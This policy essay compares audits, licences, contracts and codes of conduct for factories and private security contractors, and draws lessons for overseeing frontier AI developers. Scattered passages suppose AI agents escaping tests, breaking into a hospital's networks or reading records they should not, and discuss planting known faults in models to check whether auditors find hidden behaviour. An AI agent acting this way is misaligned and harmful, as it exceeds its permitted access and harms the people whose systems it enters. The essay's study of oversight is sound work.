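Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, treated that threshold as a natural experiment, in which the rule worked somewhat like a lottery. A workplace fined $39,000 is probably much like one fined $41,000, but only the second gets a press release. Johnson compared how other employers behaved after fines on either side of the line. He found that a press release led other workplaces to comply substantially better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. At $3,400 each,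 the average cost in the federal lottery programme, they would have cost about $714,000.

The results apply most directly to fines near $40,000, and less to very large fines, which might have made the news anyway. Publicity can't replace inspections, because an inspector has to find the violation first. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers acted to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association, in a summary of the research, points out that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect, though social media might partly make up for this.

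### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

The Gujarat audits are relevant to Ball's plan to keep private certifying bodies strict by threatening to revoke their licences. Gujarat could already revoke an auditor's certification for a false report, but auditors still filed many false reports, presumably because hardly anyone checked. Ball's commission could keep private certification and still adopt two parts of the reform. It could assign certifying bodies to developers instead of letting developers choose, and pay someone else to repeat some of the bodies' tests. But assigning the bodies would remove much of the competition between standards that Ball wants.

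Some of the reform would need adapting because there are only five to ten American frontier developers. Learning how a developer's systems work could take an auditor months, so assigning auditors at random again each year might be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors and suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Repeat checks are easier to adapt. A regulator that re-examined 20% of developers would visit only one or two a year, but it could instead repeat the tests behind 20% of every developer's results.

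Choosing which companies to inspect was important in Gujarat, but it matters less when inspectors can visit them all. Inspectors still have to decide what to look at inside each company. If they picked at random from all of a developer's experiments, they would probably miss a flaw like the one in the hospital case. They would have a much better chance of finding it if they began with the tests in which agents practise breaking into networks.

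Having so few AI developers also makes it hard to learn whether inspecting them works. The California study used 818 firms to detect a 9.4% fall in injuries, which are common events. Suppose there are ten developers, and inspections halve each one's yearly chance of causing a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without a disaster would be about 61% with inspections and 37% without them, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that the inspections had helped.

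Regulators could instead count smaller failures, such as agents that escape a test without doing much damage. But these counts would have the same problem as injury logs, because a developer under inspection would probably record more of its failures. The California researchers avoided this problem by using insurance claims, which the inspections gave nobody a new reason to change. For AI, the nearest equivalents might be compute providers' records and reports from victims. Small failures also may not have the same causes as disasters.

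The hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy in AI audits is the standardised measurement. Two technicians who measure the same pollution by the same method should get roughly the same number, and the law sets the limit. When the auditors' numbers were consistently lower than the colleges', dishonesty was the natural explanation. But two honest AI auditors may disagree about whether an agent is dangerous because they gave it different tasks or because one is more skilled. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they would have a reason to run predictable tests, and an auditor who found a flaw that everyone else had missed could lose money.

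Some checks on AI developers are nearly as repeatable as a pollution reading. A second inspector can confirm whether a test network can reach the internet, whether the developer keeps logs and whether somebody on duty has the authority to stop a test. The Gujarat evidence applies best to checks like these, and it also suggests doing them unannounced. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day of the visit. A developer with notice could likewise tidy up a test environment.

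Auditors who look for dangerous abilities and hidden behaviour need another kind of check. An examiner can train a model with a known fault, give the model to several teams and see which of them find the fault. If one team can only question the model while another can also study its weights and training data, comparing their results shows how much the extra access helps. The test is useful only to the extent that the planted fault resembles real ones, and nobody knows in advance how closely it does.

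Even an accurate audit may change little if no penalty follows. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution when auditors reported honestly and the plants risked being closed or losing their power supply. Plants only slightly over the limit seldom faced either penalty and polluted about as much as before.

Publicity might work on AI developers for the reason Johnson gives, since they compete for a small number of researchers who can easily leave. But a serious failure at an AI company is already national news, so an official press release may add less than one about a local factory does. The release would also have to wait until the developer had fixed the flaw, because publishing earlier could help attackers find it.

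## Case histories of licences and contracts for security contractors

Unlike the factories in Gujarat and the workplaces in California, which stayed where inspectors could find them, security contractors work abroad, often in war zones, and can easily move their head offices. No government has tested its rules for these contractors by random assignment, so the evidence comes from case histories. Four countries considered requiring these companies to get permission for work abroad, and three adopted some form of that requirement.

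| Country | What needs permission | Who decides | Permissions on record | How firms avoided control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Military help or guarding in an armed conflict abroad | Defence minister, advised by a committee of ministers | UN experts found two refusals and no grants | Moved, never applied or called the work humanitarian |
| United States | Military training and other defence services for foreigners | State Department, which notifies Congress of large contracts | No separate count for security contractors | Kept contracts too small for Congress to hear of them |
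| Britain | Nothing, since the government rejected licensing in 2009 | Nobody | None | They had nothing to avoid |
| Switzerland | Security and military services abroad, which firms must declare | Foreign ministry, since 2021 with economic and defence officials | 2,215 declarations and 15 bans up to 2020 | Some failed to declare |

### South Africa and the meaning of armed conflict

Executive Outcomes, a company founded in 1989, hired many former soldiers of South Africa's apartheid-era army and fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone. South Africa's new government disapproved and brought in the *Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act* (1998), which bans mercenary activity outright and forbids anyone to offer other military help abroad without permission. A company needs permission twice, once to make the offer and again for the agreement itself. A committee reviews each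 application and makes a recommendation to the minister, who may attach conditions.

The committee consists of eight cabinet ministers and three deputies, and deals mainly with arms sales. Two UN experts who visited in 2010 could not get a full account of what it had done under the Act. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2011) lists only two applications that the committee had reported to Parliament, both from 2003–04 and both refused. In 2009 the chair said the committee had not yet dealt with the Act.

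Companies had little reason to apply for permission. The Act set no deadline for deciding applications, and the committee had taken several years to decide on some arms exports. Firms that worked without permission went unpunished. The experts heard that much of the industry had moved abroad or begun operating in secret, and that between 2,000 and 4,000 South Africans might be working in Iraq.

Prosecutors brought eight cases and won six, all against individuals. The penalties varied widely. A man who had worked in the Ivory Coast conflict was fined 20,000 rand, while Mark Thatcher, who helped finance an attempted coup in Equatorial Guinea, was fined 3 million rand.

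The Act applied only where there was an armed conflict, a term it did not properly define. When it was unclear whether a conflict existed, prosecutors looked for an expert witness to testify that one did, but they could not find one for Iraq. According to *Regulating Foreign Military Involvement*, published by ICoCA, the association that oversees the industry's international code, contractors argued that the war there had ended when Saddam Hussein fell. Other firms said they were clearing mines or doing humanitarian work, which the Act did not cover.

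South Africa's parliament passed a replacement law in 2006 that would let the president declare which countries are in conflict. About 17 years later, the law was still not in force. By then a South African company, the Dyck Advisory Group, had reportedly fought insurgents in Mozambique without authorisation, and prosecutors had not charged it.

Laws on frontier AI have a trigger that is easier to check. People disagree about how to count 10^26 training operations, but a prosecutor could at least look for the number in the developer's records. The South African committee is a more relevant warning for AI regulators. When a licensing office receives no applications, the industry may be ignoring it, and someone has to investigate.

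### American export licences

The United States treats military expertise as a kind of arms export. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, a company needs the State Department's approval before it trains foreign forces or helps them use weapons. The department must notify Congress of service contracts worth $50m or more, so a company can avoid this notification by splitting a sale into smaller contracts.

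The decision to grant a licence is partly political. In *The Market for Force* (2005), the political scientist Deborah Avant describes how MPRI, a firm of retired American officers, applied for a licence to advise the government of Equatorial Guinea. Officials refused because of the country's human rights record, then changed their minds after the company lobbied them. Once a licence was granted, no office had the specific job of monitoring the training.

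The American system still produced a large penalty in 2010, when Blackwater, by then called Xe Services, agreed to pay $42m over hundreds of alleged export violations, including unauthorised offers to train troops in southern Sudan. Evidence was probably easier to get than in the South African cases, because a company's own letters and invoices can show that it made an offer without permission. But the settlement left Blackwater free to win more government contracts.

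### Britain's refusal

Britain began to consider licences after Sandline, a London-based company, delivered arms to Sierra Leone despite an embargo. British companies needed no licence to sell military services in 2002, according to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. A government consultation paper, *Private Military Companies*, had just set out six options: a ban on military work abroad, a ban on recruiting for it, a licence for each contract, a register with advance notice of each bid, a general licence for each company, and a voluntary code. In the foreword, Straw, then foreign secretary, described licensing as a possible way to tell reputable companies from disreputable ones.

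Later that year a parliamentary committee recommended a mixture of general and specific licences. Seven years later, in April 2009, the government proposed a voluntary code, backed by a promise to hire only companies that met high standards. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Human Rights Annual Report 2008* gives the government's reasons. Breaches would probably happen abroad, where evidence is hard to collect, and companies might move offshore or pass the work to subcontractors. The government also thought a licensing system would cost too much for the size of the problem.

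The foreign secretary, David Miliband, cited South Africa as proof that a law would not work, and said he thought there had been no prosecutions under the South African law. He was wrong, since the first guilty plea came in 2003, although no company had been prosecuted.

White (2016), in *Regulation of the Private Military and Security Sector*, has a good answer to the problem of gathering evidence abroad. A licence could require a company to vet and train its guards and to assess how a contract might affect people in the country concerned. British officials could check most of this at home and would need to investigate abroad only in the worst cases. The Campaign Against the Arms Trade told the committee that the government had tightened controls on arms dealers even though they too could move offshore.

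White also questions the government's estimate that a voluntary code would cover 90% of the industry, because the companies that abuse people are probably in the other 10%. He attributes the refusal partly to timing, since Britain had come to rely on contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan, the industry had become better at lobbying, and money was short after the financial crisis. The committee was also unconvinced by the government and asked for legislation. Hansard (2010) shows that the next government kept the voluntary code and the plan to use its power as a buyer.

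Britain didn't try licences, so we can't tell from its record whether they would have driven companies away. South Africa's experience suggests that the fear was reasonable, at least where a licence is hard to get and nobody checks who has one. White's answer applies even better to frontier AI, where the important decisions come early, as Mouratidi observed.

### Switzerland's fourteen days

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013) bans both taking a direct part in hostilities and providing services that the customer will probably use for serious human rights violations. For most other security work abroad, a company must declare what it plans to do, for whom and with which staff. The authority then has 14 days to say whether it will open a review. A review should take 30 days, but officials can extend it. It may end in a ban.

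The Act officially imposes a duty to declare, but a company must wait for an answer before it starts, so the duty works much like a licence. Most cases, however, require very little from the company or the government. The Act also covers anyone who controls a foreign security company from Switzerland, which closes one of the loopholes that worried the British. Failing to declare is a crime, and officials can search a company's premises without warning if it refuses to cooperate.

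Companies made 2,215 declarations between September 2015 and the end of 2020, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's *2020 annual report on the implementation of the Federal Act* (FDFA, 2021). The ministry opened 69 reviews and issued 15 bans, or about one ban for every 150 declarations.

Two of those bans caused most of the trouble. In June 2019 the ministry told Pilatus, an aircraft maker, to stop supporting the armed forces of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were fighting in Yemen. The FDFA's *2019 annual report on the implementation of the Federal Act* (2020) records that the ministry also filed a complaint that Pilatus had failed to report the work properly, but prosecutors dropped it. Members of parliament proposed several motions against the ministry's reading of the law, including one about preventing an "exodus" of companies important to national security.

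A court then annulled the ban. Swissinfo's *Pilatus can continue to work in Saudi Arabia and the UAE* explains that the judges thought the ministry should have considered Switzerland's prosperity and independence, and referred the case to the Federal Council, the national cabinet. The ministry could still appeal.

By 2021 the Swiss government had narrowed its definition of military support and exempted services closely tied to an export that complied with other laws. Under the *Ordinance of 24 June 2015 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2015), as amended, the foreign ministry (FDFA) now needs the agreement of economic and defence officials to impose a ban. Declarations fell from 495 in 2020 to 157 in 2021, and the FDFA's *Private security services provided abroad in 2021* (2022) attributes the fall to the new rules.

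Some of the old declarations were duplicates, because the same job could fall under the security law and two export laws, but others may have been worth seeing. The FDFA's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of the Federal Act* (2026) counts 82 declarations, one review and no bans. Companies asked about another 68 activities that did not need declaring, so even the narrower definition leaves firms unsure. Prosecutors punished one person for failing to declare, and the ministry filed two new criminal complaints.

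The Swiss procedure could be adapted to dangerous AI tests. In the hospital case, the developer would have declared its plan to let an agent practise breaking into networks, then waited up to two weeks to hear if the authority had questions. This would add little burden to routine tests. It would work only if the officials knew enough to pick out dangerous tests, and if the government supported them when they stopped an important company. In the Pilatus case, the government did not give them that support.

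### DynCorp in Bosnia

Licences matter less when a government is the customer, because it can write its demands into the contract. After the Bosnian war, the United States hired the American company DynCorp to supply the American officers for a UN police mission. DynCorp also supplied mechanics for army helicopters in Bosnia. Employees under both contracts were accused of paying for sex with trafficked women, and some were accused of buying women. Human Rights Watch collected much of the evidence in *Hopes Betrayed* (2002).

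Ben Johnston, a DynCorp mechanic, told army investigators in 2000 that colleagues had bought women. Kathryn Bolkovac, a police officer from Nebraska who investigated abuses for the UN mission, emailed her superiors about trafficking that October. DynCorp dismissed both. A British employment tribunal found in 2002 that the company had dismissed Bolkovac because of what she reported, and DynCorp settled with Johnston soon afterwards.

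DynCorp sent several of the accused home, and none of them was prosecuted. The UN police had immunity from Bosnian law. Army investigators thought they had no power over civilian mechanics and passed the matter to the Bosnian police, who believed the mechanics were immune too. In November 2000 Congress passed a law that let American courts try civilians working for the military abroad, but it came too late for the mechanics and did not cover police officers hired through the State Department.

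The State Department could have filled some of this gap by stopping payment under the contract. It chose not to, and in 2003 it hired DynCorp again to help train the Iraqi police. That year Congress required government contracts to include a clause letting the government cancel if the contractor's staff took part in trafficking. The clause makes cancelling easier, but the agency still decides whether to cancel, and it may badly need the contractor.

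### Interrogators on a computer contract

In 2003 the US army in Iraq wanted more interrogators quickly, so it used an existing contract for information technology instead of writing a new one. The Interior Department, which normally looks after public land and wildlife, managed the contract for the army for a fee from an office in Arizona. The supplier was CACI, an American company that had recently bought the business holding the contract. Some of its interrogators went to Abu Ghraib, the prison near Baghdad where guards and interrogators abused detainees.

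General George Fay, who investigated military intelligence at the prison, reported in 2004 that the official responsible for checking CACI's work was not based there. Soldiers were unsure who was in charge of the contractors, and a CACI employee had helped write the description of the work. A separate army inspection found that about a third of the contract interrogators had no formal military training in interrogation.

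In *Interagency Contracting* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that ten of eleven orders placed in this way went beyond what the underlying contracts allowed. The officials in Arizona knew how to buy services but did not know what happened in the interrogation rooms, and the army, which knew more about interrogation, left them to manage the contract. Courts martial convicted several soldiers over the abuse, but no contractor faced criminal charges, and former detainees had to sue CACI for compensation.

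Buyers of AI could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose a hospital already buys computing power from a cloud company and adds an AI agent to the same contract. Its purchasing staff can check whether the servers were running, but they may have no way to tell whether the agent is reading records it shouldn't, and the contract may not entitle them to find out.

### Nisour Square

Blackwater's guards in Baghdad also worked for the State Department. There had been plenty of warning before the killings in Nisour Square in September 2007. Staff of a congressional committee counted 195 shooting incidents since 2005 in the company's own reports, and Blackwater had fired first in more than 80% of them. After the killings, the department put its own agents in the convoys and cameras in the vehicles, which it could have done earlier.

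The criminal case took more than a decade. An order by the American-led occupation authority protected contractors from Iraqi courts. The American law on civilians abroad had been extended to other agencies' contractors, but only if their work supported the Defense Department's mission. Prosecutors had to argue that guarding diplomats supported that mission because it freed soldiers for other duties.

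State Department investigators had questioned the guards straight after the shooting. Under the rules for those interviews, the guards could lose their jobs if they refused to answer, but their answers could not be used against them. In 2009 a judge dismissed the charges because prosecutors had relied on those statements. An appeals court revived the case in 2011.

In October 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and three other guards, Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard, of manslaughter. A fifth guard had already pleaded guilty. Slatten received a life sentence and the other three 30 years each. The appeals court ordered a new trial for Slatten in 2017 and found the 30-year sentences too harsh. A jury convicted him again in 2018, and a judge cut the other three men's sentences to between 12 and 15 years. In December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four.

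The State Department renewed Blackwater's contract seven months after the shooting. It replaced the company in Baghdad only in 2009, after Iraq refused to give Blackwater an operating licence. Iraq was probably more willing than the State Department to exclude Blackwater because the Iraqi government depended on the company much less than American diplomats did. Blackwater stayed in business after losing the work in Iraq, changing its name to Xe Services in 2009 and Academi in 2011. White takes this as a sign that excluding a company achieves little if it can go on trading.

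The compelled statements are also relevant to AI incidents. After a break-in, the regulator needs the developer's engineers to say quickly what the agent can do and how to stop it. The engineers may keep quiet if their statements can be used in a prosecution. If the law protects the statements, prosecutors need to collect their evidence separately from the start.

### The cost of too few overseers

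Congress created the Commission on Wartime Contracting in 2008 to examine the contracting system as a whole rather than individual scandals. Its eight members, from both parties, held 25 public hearings and questioned officials and companies in Iraq and Afghanistan. Their final report, *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011), estimated that the United States had lost between $31bn and $60bn to waste and fraud, out of about $206bn spent on contracts and grants for the two wars since 2002.

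The commission reached this range by putting waste at 10–20% of spending and fraud at 5–9%. Adding the low figures gives 15%, or $31bn, and adding the high ones gives 29%, or $60bn. The percentages rest on the commission's judgement and on general estimates of fraud, because nobody had audited a random sample of the contracts. The total is useful as an informed guess, but $31bn is not a measured minimum.

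The commission had firmer evidence about staffing. In 2010 the government employed more than 260,000 contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan, at times outnumbering the troops. Checking their work on site was often an extra duty for a soldier or official who already had a full-time job. Many of these overseers had little training and went home soon after learning the work. Agencies also failed to record how well companies had performed, so the next buyer could unknowingly hire a bad one.

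On the commission's figures, adding inspectors would not have cost very much. If oversight had added 1% to spending, about $2bn, it would have paid for itself by preventing one fifteenth of the lowest estimate of losses. The commission also recommended that agencies consider whether they could supervise a task before giving it to a contractor, a question the army could have asked about interrogation in 2003.

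### Dickinson's contract terms

Laura Dickinson, an American law professor, thinks contracts could do much more. In *Public Law Values in a Privatized World* (2006), she reported that none of the 60 published contracts she looked at for work in Iraq had specific terms requiring the contractor to obey human rights rules. American states that hire companies to run prisons often write far more detailed contracts. She developed the argument in *Outsourcing War and Peace* (2011).

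Dickinson proposes that the contract specify the training staff must complete before they start, instead of leaving it to the company to find qualified people. She wants the government to have enough trained people on site to monitor the work, and outside bodies to accredit contractors and check their performance. Employees and local people should be able to complain to an independent body, with protection for those who report abuse. She would also let some victims sue under the contract as if they were parties to it, and give the government smaller penalties to use before it has to cancel the contract.

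Each of these terms addresses a failure in the cases above. A training clause would have given the army grounds to reject some of CACI's interrogators. Monitors in the convoys might have stopped Blackwater's guards from shooting first so often. Johnston and Bolkovac needed protection from their employer.

A case at the British embassy in Baghdad shows how much the complaints procedure matters. In 2007 Iraqi women working there accused managers of KBR, which ran services for the embassy, of sexual abuse. The Foreign Office left KBR to investigate. Human Rights Watch told the Foreign Affairs Committee that no KBR managers were disciplined, while the woman who complained and the local staff who supported her lost their jobs.

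When an employee made new allegations of bullying in 2009, two officials and two KBR staff from Britain arrived within four days. They found that five local employees had abused and intimidated colleagues and that KBR's managers had failed to deal with it. KBR dismissed the five and took a manager off the contract, and the Foreign Office added clauses on standards of behaviour. The comparison is rough because the two sets of allegations differed, but the committee was surely right to ask that officials join every investigation of serious misconduct and that future contracts require this.

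Dickinson's terms have limits. Hart and his co-authors explained why a contract cannot specify every kind of quality, and a guard's judgement in a crowded square is an example. A clause also achieves little if the customer doesn't want to enforce it, as happened with DynCorp and Blackwater. Finally, the terms are suited to a customer that wants more restraint than the company does. That was not the case in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the use of its models.

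Letting outsiders sue under a contract might be the most useful of her ideas for AI. A compute provider could require every developer that rents its machines to promise to compensate people whose systems the developer's agents enter, and the contract could state that those people can enforce the promise. The hospital in the break-in example would then have a claim without having to prove negligence. Developers would resist such a clause, and those that own their data centres would not have to sign it.

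### How often the instruments fail

We know about these cases because something went badly wrong and somebody reported it. Nobody writes about an uneventful convoy, or about an interrogator whose supervisor sent him home in the first week. The cases are good evidence of how licences and contracts fail: companies do not apply for licences, the person who should be checking is somewhere else, or the government needs the company too much to punish it. We cannot estimate from them how often this happens, whether in one contract out of ten or one out of a thousand.

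Any difference in results between South Africa and Switzerland may be due to the companies rather than the laws. South Africa had thousands of experienced soldiers looking for work, while many of the Swiss declarations came from manufacturers and small security firms.

Even accurate counts can be hard to interpret. Switzerland's 15 bans in 2,215 declarations may mean that the law discourages companies from proposing bad work, or that the worst companies don't declare theirs. Blackwater's 195 incidents include only those its guards chose to report. To learn more, researchers would need the number of jobs as well as the number of scandals, and an independent check on both.

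An AI licensing office could start collecting those figures in its first year, by publishing each application, refusal and inspection and by looking for companies that should have applied but did not. A legal duty to keep records does not guarantee that anyone will keep them. South Africa's Act required a register of every permission granted, but the UN Human Rights Council's experts could not establish whether anyone had created it.

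## Codes of conduct and certification for security contractors

While British ministers were turning against licences, Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led talks on what the law already required of governments that deal with security contractors. The talks produced the Montreux Document in 2008. A code for the companies followed in 2010, and an association to oversee it in 2013. The system also depends on auditors, who check companies against technical standards, and on customers, who can refuse to hire a company that hasn't joined the association.

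### From a statement of law to a certificate

The Montreux Document first restates duties that governments already have, such as a hiring state's duty to see that its contractors respect the law of armed conflict. It then lists good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it. Forty-nine states had endorsed it by November 2013, according to *Beating Blackwater* (Shah, 2014). Shah points out that the document concerns armed conflict, where security companies do only a fraction of their work.

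The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers places duties on security companies. Lubin counts 70 provisions, on matters such as the use of force, detention, incident reports and complaints. Companies must also take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody uses their goods or services to violate human rights.

For its first three years, the Code relied on each company that signed it to police itself, much like the promises AI companies have made about safety. Cockayne (2013), in *Private security's new accountability regime?*, counted 592 signatories and found no mechanism to enforce their commitments.

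The association, known as ICoCA, was meant to fix this. Companies, governments and civil society groups each hold four of the twelve seats on its board. A company goes through these steps:

1. It applies and pays a joining fee. The association's staff look into its background, and the board decides whether to admit it.
2. It joins at one of three levels. Affiliates are at the lowest level, and many use it as their first step towards a recognised standard. A transitional member has passed a review of its written policies and promised to get certified by a set date. ICoCA's *Transitional Member Certificate NEC Security Services* (2024) gave one Ugandan company 28 months.
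3. To become a certified member, it hires an outside auditor to compare its procedures with a recognised standard. The association then decides whether to certify it.
4. It reports on itself every year. The association also follows the news about it, visits some sites and hears from local civil society groups.
5. Anyone it harms can complain to the association, which may press the company to improve its own complaints procedure, refer the case elsewhere or help the two sides to agree on a remedy.
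6. If it won't cooperate, the association can expel it.

The main standards for the third step are PSC.1 and ISO 18788. PSC.1 is an American standard that draws on the Code, and the Pentagon requires its security contractors to follow it. ISO 18788 is a similar, later international standard. Both describe a management system, meaning the way a company assesses risks, trains staff, records incidents and corrects mistakes. An auditor can check that these procedures exist and that staff use them, but will rarely be there when a guard has to decide whether to shoot. The company also normally chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

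A customer can require any part of this in a contract. A tender that asks only for "membership" may admit a company that has shown the association its policies but has never been audited.

### Whether participation has declined

Lubin describes a "significant decline" in the number of states and companies participating in the system, but gives no figures. The sentence does not appear in a version of the essay on the association's own blog.

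The claim is right about companies if the comparison starts with the early signatories, of which Shah counted more than 708. By the end of October 2025 the association had 177 companies, a quarter as many, according to ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025): 85 certified, 22 transitional and 70 affiliates. But signing the Code and joining the association are different commitments. Most of the signatories apparently lost interest once membership meant fees, reports and possible complaints, so 708 is probably a poor measure of how many companies were ever willing to let someone check on them.

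ICoCA says its company membership has grown by nearly 18% a year since 2022. Its *Q1 2026 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) put the total at 189 companies in April 2026, more than half of them certified. The minutes also record a rise in member governments from three in 2017 to ten, with Belize and Panama the latest to join. That is still a small number, and staff told the board that years of trying to recruit governments had brought limited results.

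The association's staff attributed the growth in the number of companies largely to customers' tenders. Buyers in Iraq and Somalia increasingly ask for certification, and some Swiss embassies put it in their contracts. An oil pipeline project from Uganda to the Tanzanian coast requires every security company working on it to be a member. The association estimates that customers drive about 90% of demand.

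### Complaints, visits and expulsions

ICoCA's published figures for 2025 are inconsistent. Its annual report covers the year to the end of October, and it keeps a separate table on its website.

| | Annual report | Website table |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 9, plus 9 rejected because they did not concern security companies | 14, of which 10 concerned members |
| Active concerns about compliance | 7 | 13 |
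| Memberships terminated | 0 | 1 |

ICoCA's *Membership Update Q3 2025* (2025) adds a third figure for terminations, two between July and September alone. The sources may cover different months or define termination differently. For example, only some may count companies that stop paying their fees. Still, if expulsion is the main punishment, customers need to know which companies have been expelled and why.

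The website table lists 57 complaints since the association began work, 23 of them about members. Neither the table nor the annual report gives the number resolved. Some of the complaints come from guards who say their employer has not paid them, so the total is not a count of abuses against local people. Even if it were, a low number could mean either that members behave well or that people living near a mine do not know about the association's office in Geneva.

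The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) has few people to check how security companies behave. In 2024 it had no more than ten full-time staff and spent about 77,000 Swiss francs on travel. By late 2025 it was working with members and affiliates in 106 countries and sea areas. Companies paid 39% of its income in 2024 and governments just over half. It spent 266,000 francs more than it received that year, which cut its reserve by more than half.

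In December 2024 it carried out what it calls its first field-based review, at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. UN human rights experts had reported allegations of abuse at the mine and mentioned the certified company that guards it. The reviewers spoke to guards, managers, police, civil society groups and local representatives. They found no credible evidence that the company had taken part in abuses or broken the Code.

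The review did not investigate the Tanzanian police, who also work around the mine. This is understandable, since police forces do not sign the Code, but it means the review cannot settle whether people at the mine suffered abuse. The association sent its full findings and recommendations to the company and to Barrick, and put a summary in its annual report, from which readers cannot judge how thoroughly the reviewers looked.

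The association also sent staff to Albania and Kenya in early 2026 to present awards to security companies and write up their good practices. Visits for these purposes are unlikely to uncover much bad practice.

Subcontracting is another weak point. In April 2026, ICoCA listed better oversight of subcontracting among its priorities, because certified companies sometimes pass work to smaller firms. A customer who hires a certified company may then get guards from a firm that nobody has assessed.

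None of these figures shows whether members commit fewer abuses than other companies. Large companies bidding for embassy contracts might well behave better than the rest of the industry even if the Code had no effect, so a fair test would compare members with similar non-members doing similar jobs. It would also count abuses using a source that neither group controls.

### A signatory in Somalia

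In 2012 a UN panel alleged that a group of security companies had been involved in deaths during training in Somalia, and possibly in attacks on civilians there. The companies, at least one of which had signed the Code, were based in or worked from Britain, Australia, Lebanon, South Africa and Uganda.

The Code requires signatories to offer victims a way to complain, so Cockayne wrote to the companies to ask what they were doing about it. Only one replied, denying everything and warning that it would take measures to protect its reputation if he pursued the matter. He understood this as a threat to sue for defamation. When he wrote about the case in 2013, none of the five countries had publicly taken action against the companies.

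The association did not yet exist, so the case shows what a signature alone achieved. Today a victim could take a complaint about a member to someone other than the company. But as Lubin points out, the association cannot demand documents or make binding rulings, so a company that responded as this one did could still withhold the evidence. It would risk expulsion, which matters more now that some customers in Somalia ask for certification.

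### Guards at aid sites in Gaza

In May 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private organisation with American and Israeli backing, began handing out food in Gaza under armed guard. Shomrim's *The Man Behind Security for the Gaza Humanitarian Aid Project* describes the American company Safe Reach Solutions as responsible for overall security. Its subcontractor UG Solutions, also an American company, supplied guards.

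A contract therefore bound UG Solutions to Safe Reach Solutions, but it gave outsiders little information. Before an earlier job at a vehicle checkpoint in Gaza, a UG Solutions spokesman said the company had settled its rules on when guards could open fire but declined to disclose them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Middle East Eye found that Safe Reach Solutions had registered in Israel as a foreign company less than two weeks before the food distribution began. Registration is not a licence for armed work, and it is unclear whether either company held such a licence or had joined the Code.

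The Montreux Document did not fit the arrangement well, because it gives the heaviest duties to the state that hires a contractor, and here the immediate customers were a foundation and another company. The United States still had duties as the companies' home state. It also had some leverage, since it announced $30m for the foundation in June (ICVA, *Statement on the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation*, 2025). A government that pays for a project can require every security company on it to be certified, just as the owners of the Ugandan pipeline require membership.

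A Palestinian NGO factsheet on the PNGO Portal (2025) argues that the whole model contradicted the Montreux Document. Opinio Juris' *The Cost of Aid* (2025) argues more narrowly that the document and the Code were written for guarding and are poorly suited to an operation that also gathers data on the people who come for food. If contractors used such data to help select targets, they could lose their civilian protection from attack.

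The law of armed conflict applied to the companies whether or not they had signed a code of conduct. On 23 June 2025, fifteen organisations warned everyone involved in the foundation's work that they might be complicit in war crimes. Hundreds of Palestinians had died since the distribution began, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ joins call to end militarized aid operations in Gaza* (2025).

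Who killed the people seeking food is central to any claim against the contractors. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* accuses Israeli forces of war crimes for such killings. Its researchers interviewed Anthony Aguilar, a former American officer who had worked for UG Solutions at the sites. Associated Press reports, relayed by Middle East Eye, allege that the contractors themselves used live ammunition and stun grenades. UG Solutions denies that its staff committed war crimes and told NDTV that its guards worked mainly with bullhorns, sound grenades and pepper spray.

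The BBC reported that at least ten members of an American motorcycle club known for hostility to Islam were working for UG Solutions in Gaza, seven of them in senior positions, according to Shafaq News' *US company's 'Infidel' guard team for Gaza aid sparks outcry* (2025). The company defended its hiring. The Code requires companies to vet their staff, but the association would have had authority to take up a complaint only if UG Solutions was a member.

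Pressure came mostly from journalists, campaigners and politicians. Senator Welch's office published a letter requesting that all records be preserved and questioning whether staff knew that the International Criminal Court might claim jurisdiction over them. The foundation closed after about six months, following a ceasefire. UG Solutions kept looking for work. In October 2025 it told The Intercept that it had stepped up vetting and training, and it hired a lobbying firm in Washington. In February 2026 it was in talks about a new role with the Board of Peace, the body overseeing Gaza under President Trump's plan, according to The New Arab's *US firm in Gaza aid programme, criticised by UN, in talks*.

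### What expulsion costs a company

Critics of the Code had seen earlier attempts at self-regulation fail. In the 2000s the industry's trade associations wrote codes and were supposed to accredit companies that followed them. Shah reports that these associations stayed close to the executives they were meant to watch, had no independent power to punish and often served to make the industry look respectable. The political scientist Renée de Nevers also found the associations' self-regulation weak.

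ICoCA is harder for companies to control, because they hold only a third of the seats on its board. But its main sanction is still expulsion, and Lubin observes that expulsion works only if governments require membership when they hire contractors. Expulsion could ruin a company that earns 80% of its revenue from customers who insist on membership, so that company has good reason to cooperate with an investigation. A company that earns only 5% of its revenue from such customers might prefer to leave.

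A certification scheme for AI developers would have the same problem. A developer that sells mainly to hospitals, banks and ministries would lose a lot of business without a certificate if those customers all demanded one, but a developer that earns its money from public subscriptions would not, unless the public cared about the certificate too.

Shah doubted in 2014 that buyers could do enough, because defence budgets in America and western Europe were shrinking, and the countries where spending was growing had poor human rights records and little reason to insist on the Code. Shah was partly right. Most early signatories are not members, but demand has spread to buyers Shah did not have in mind, including oil companies and customers in Iraq.

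Dickinson is more hopeful about combining public and private rules. Companies, governments and campaigners can agree on a detailed standard faster than states can agree on a treaty, and a government can then make the standard binding by writing it into a contract, as the Pentagon did with PSC.1. But the government might not enforce the clause, as happened with DynCorp and Blackwater.

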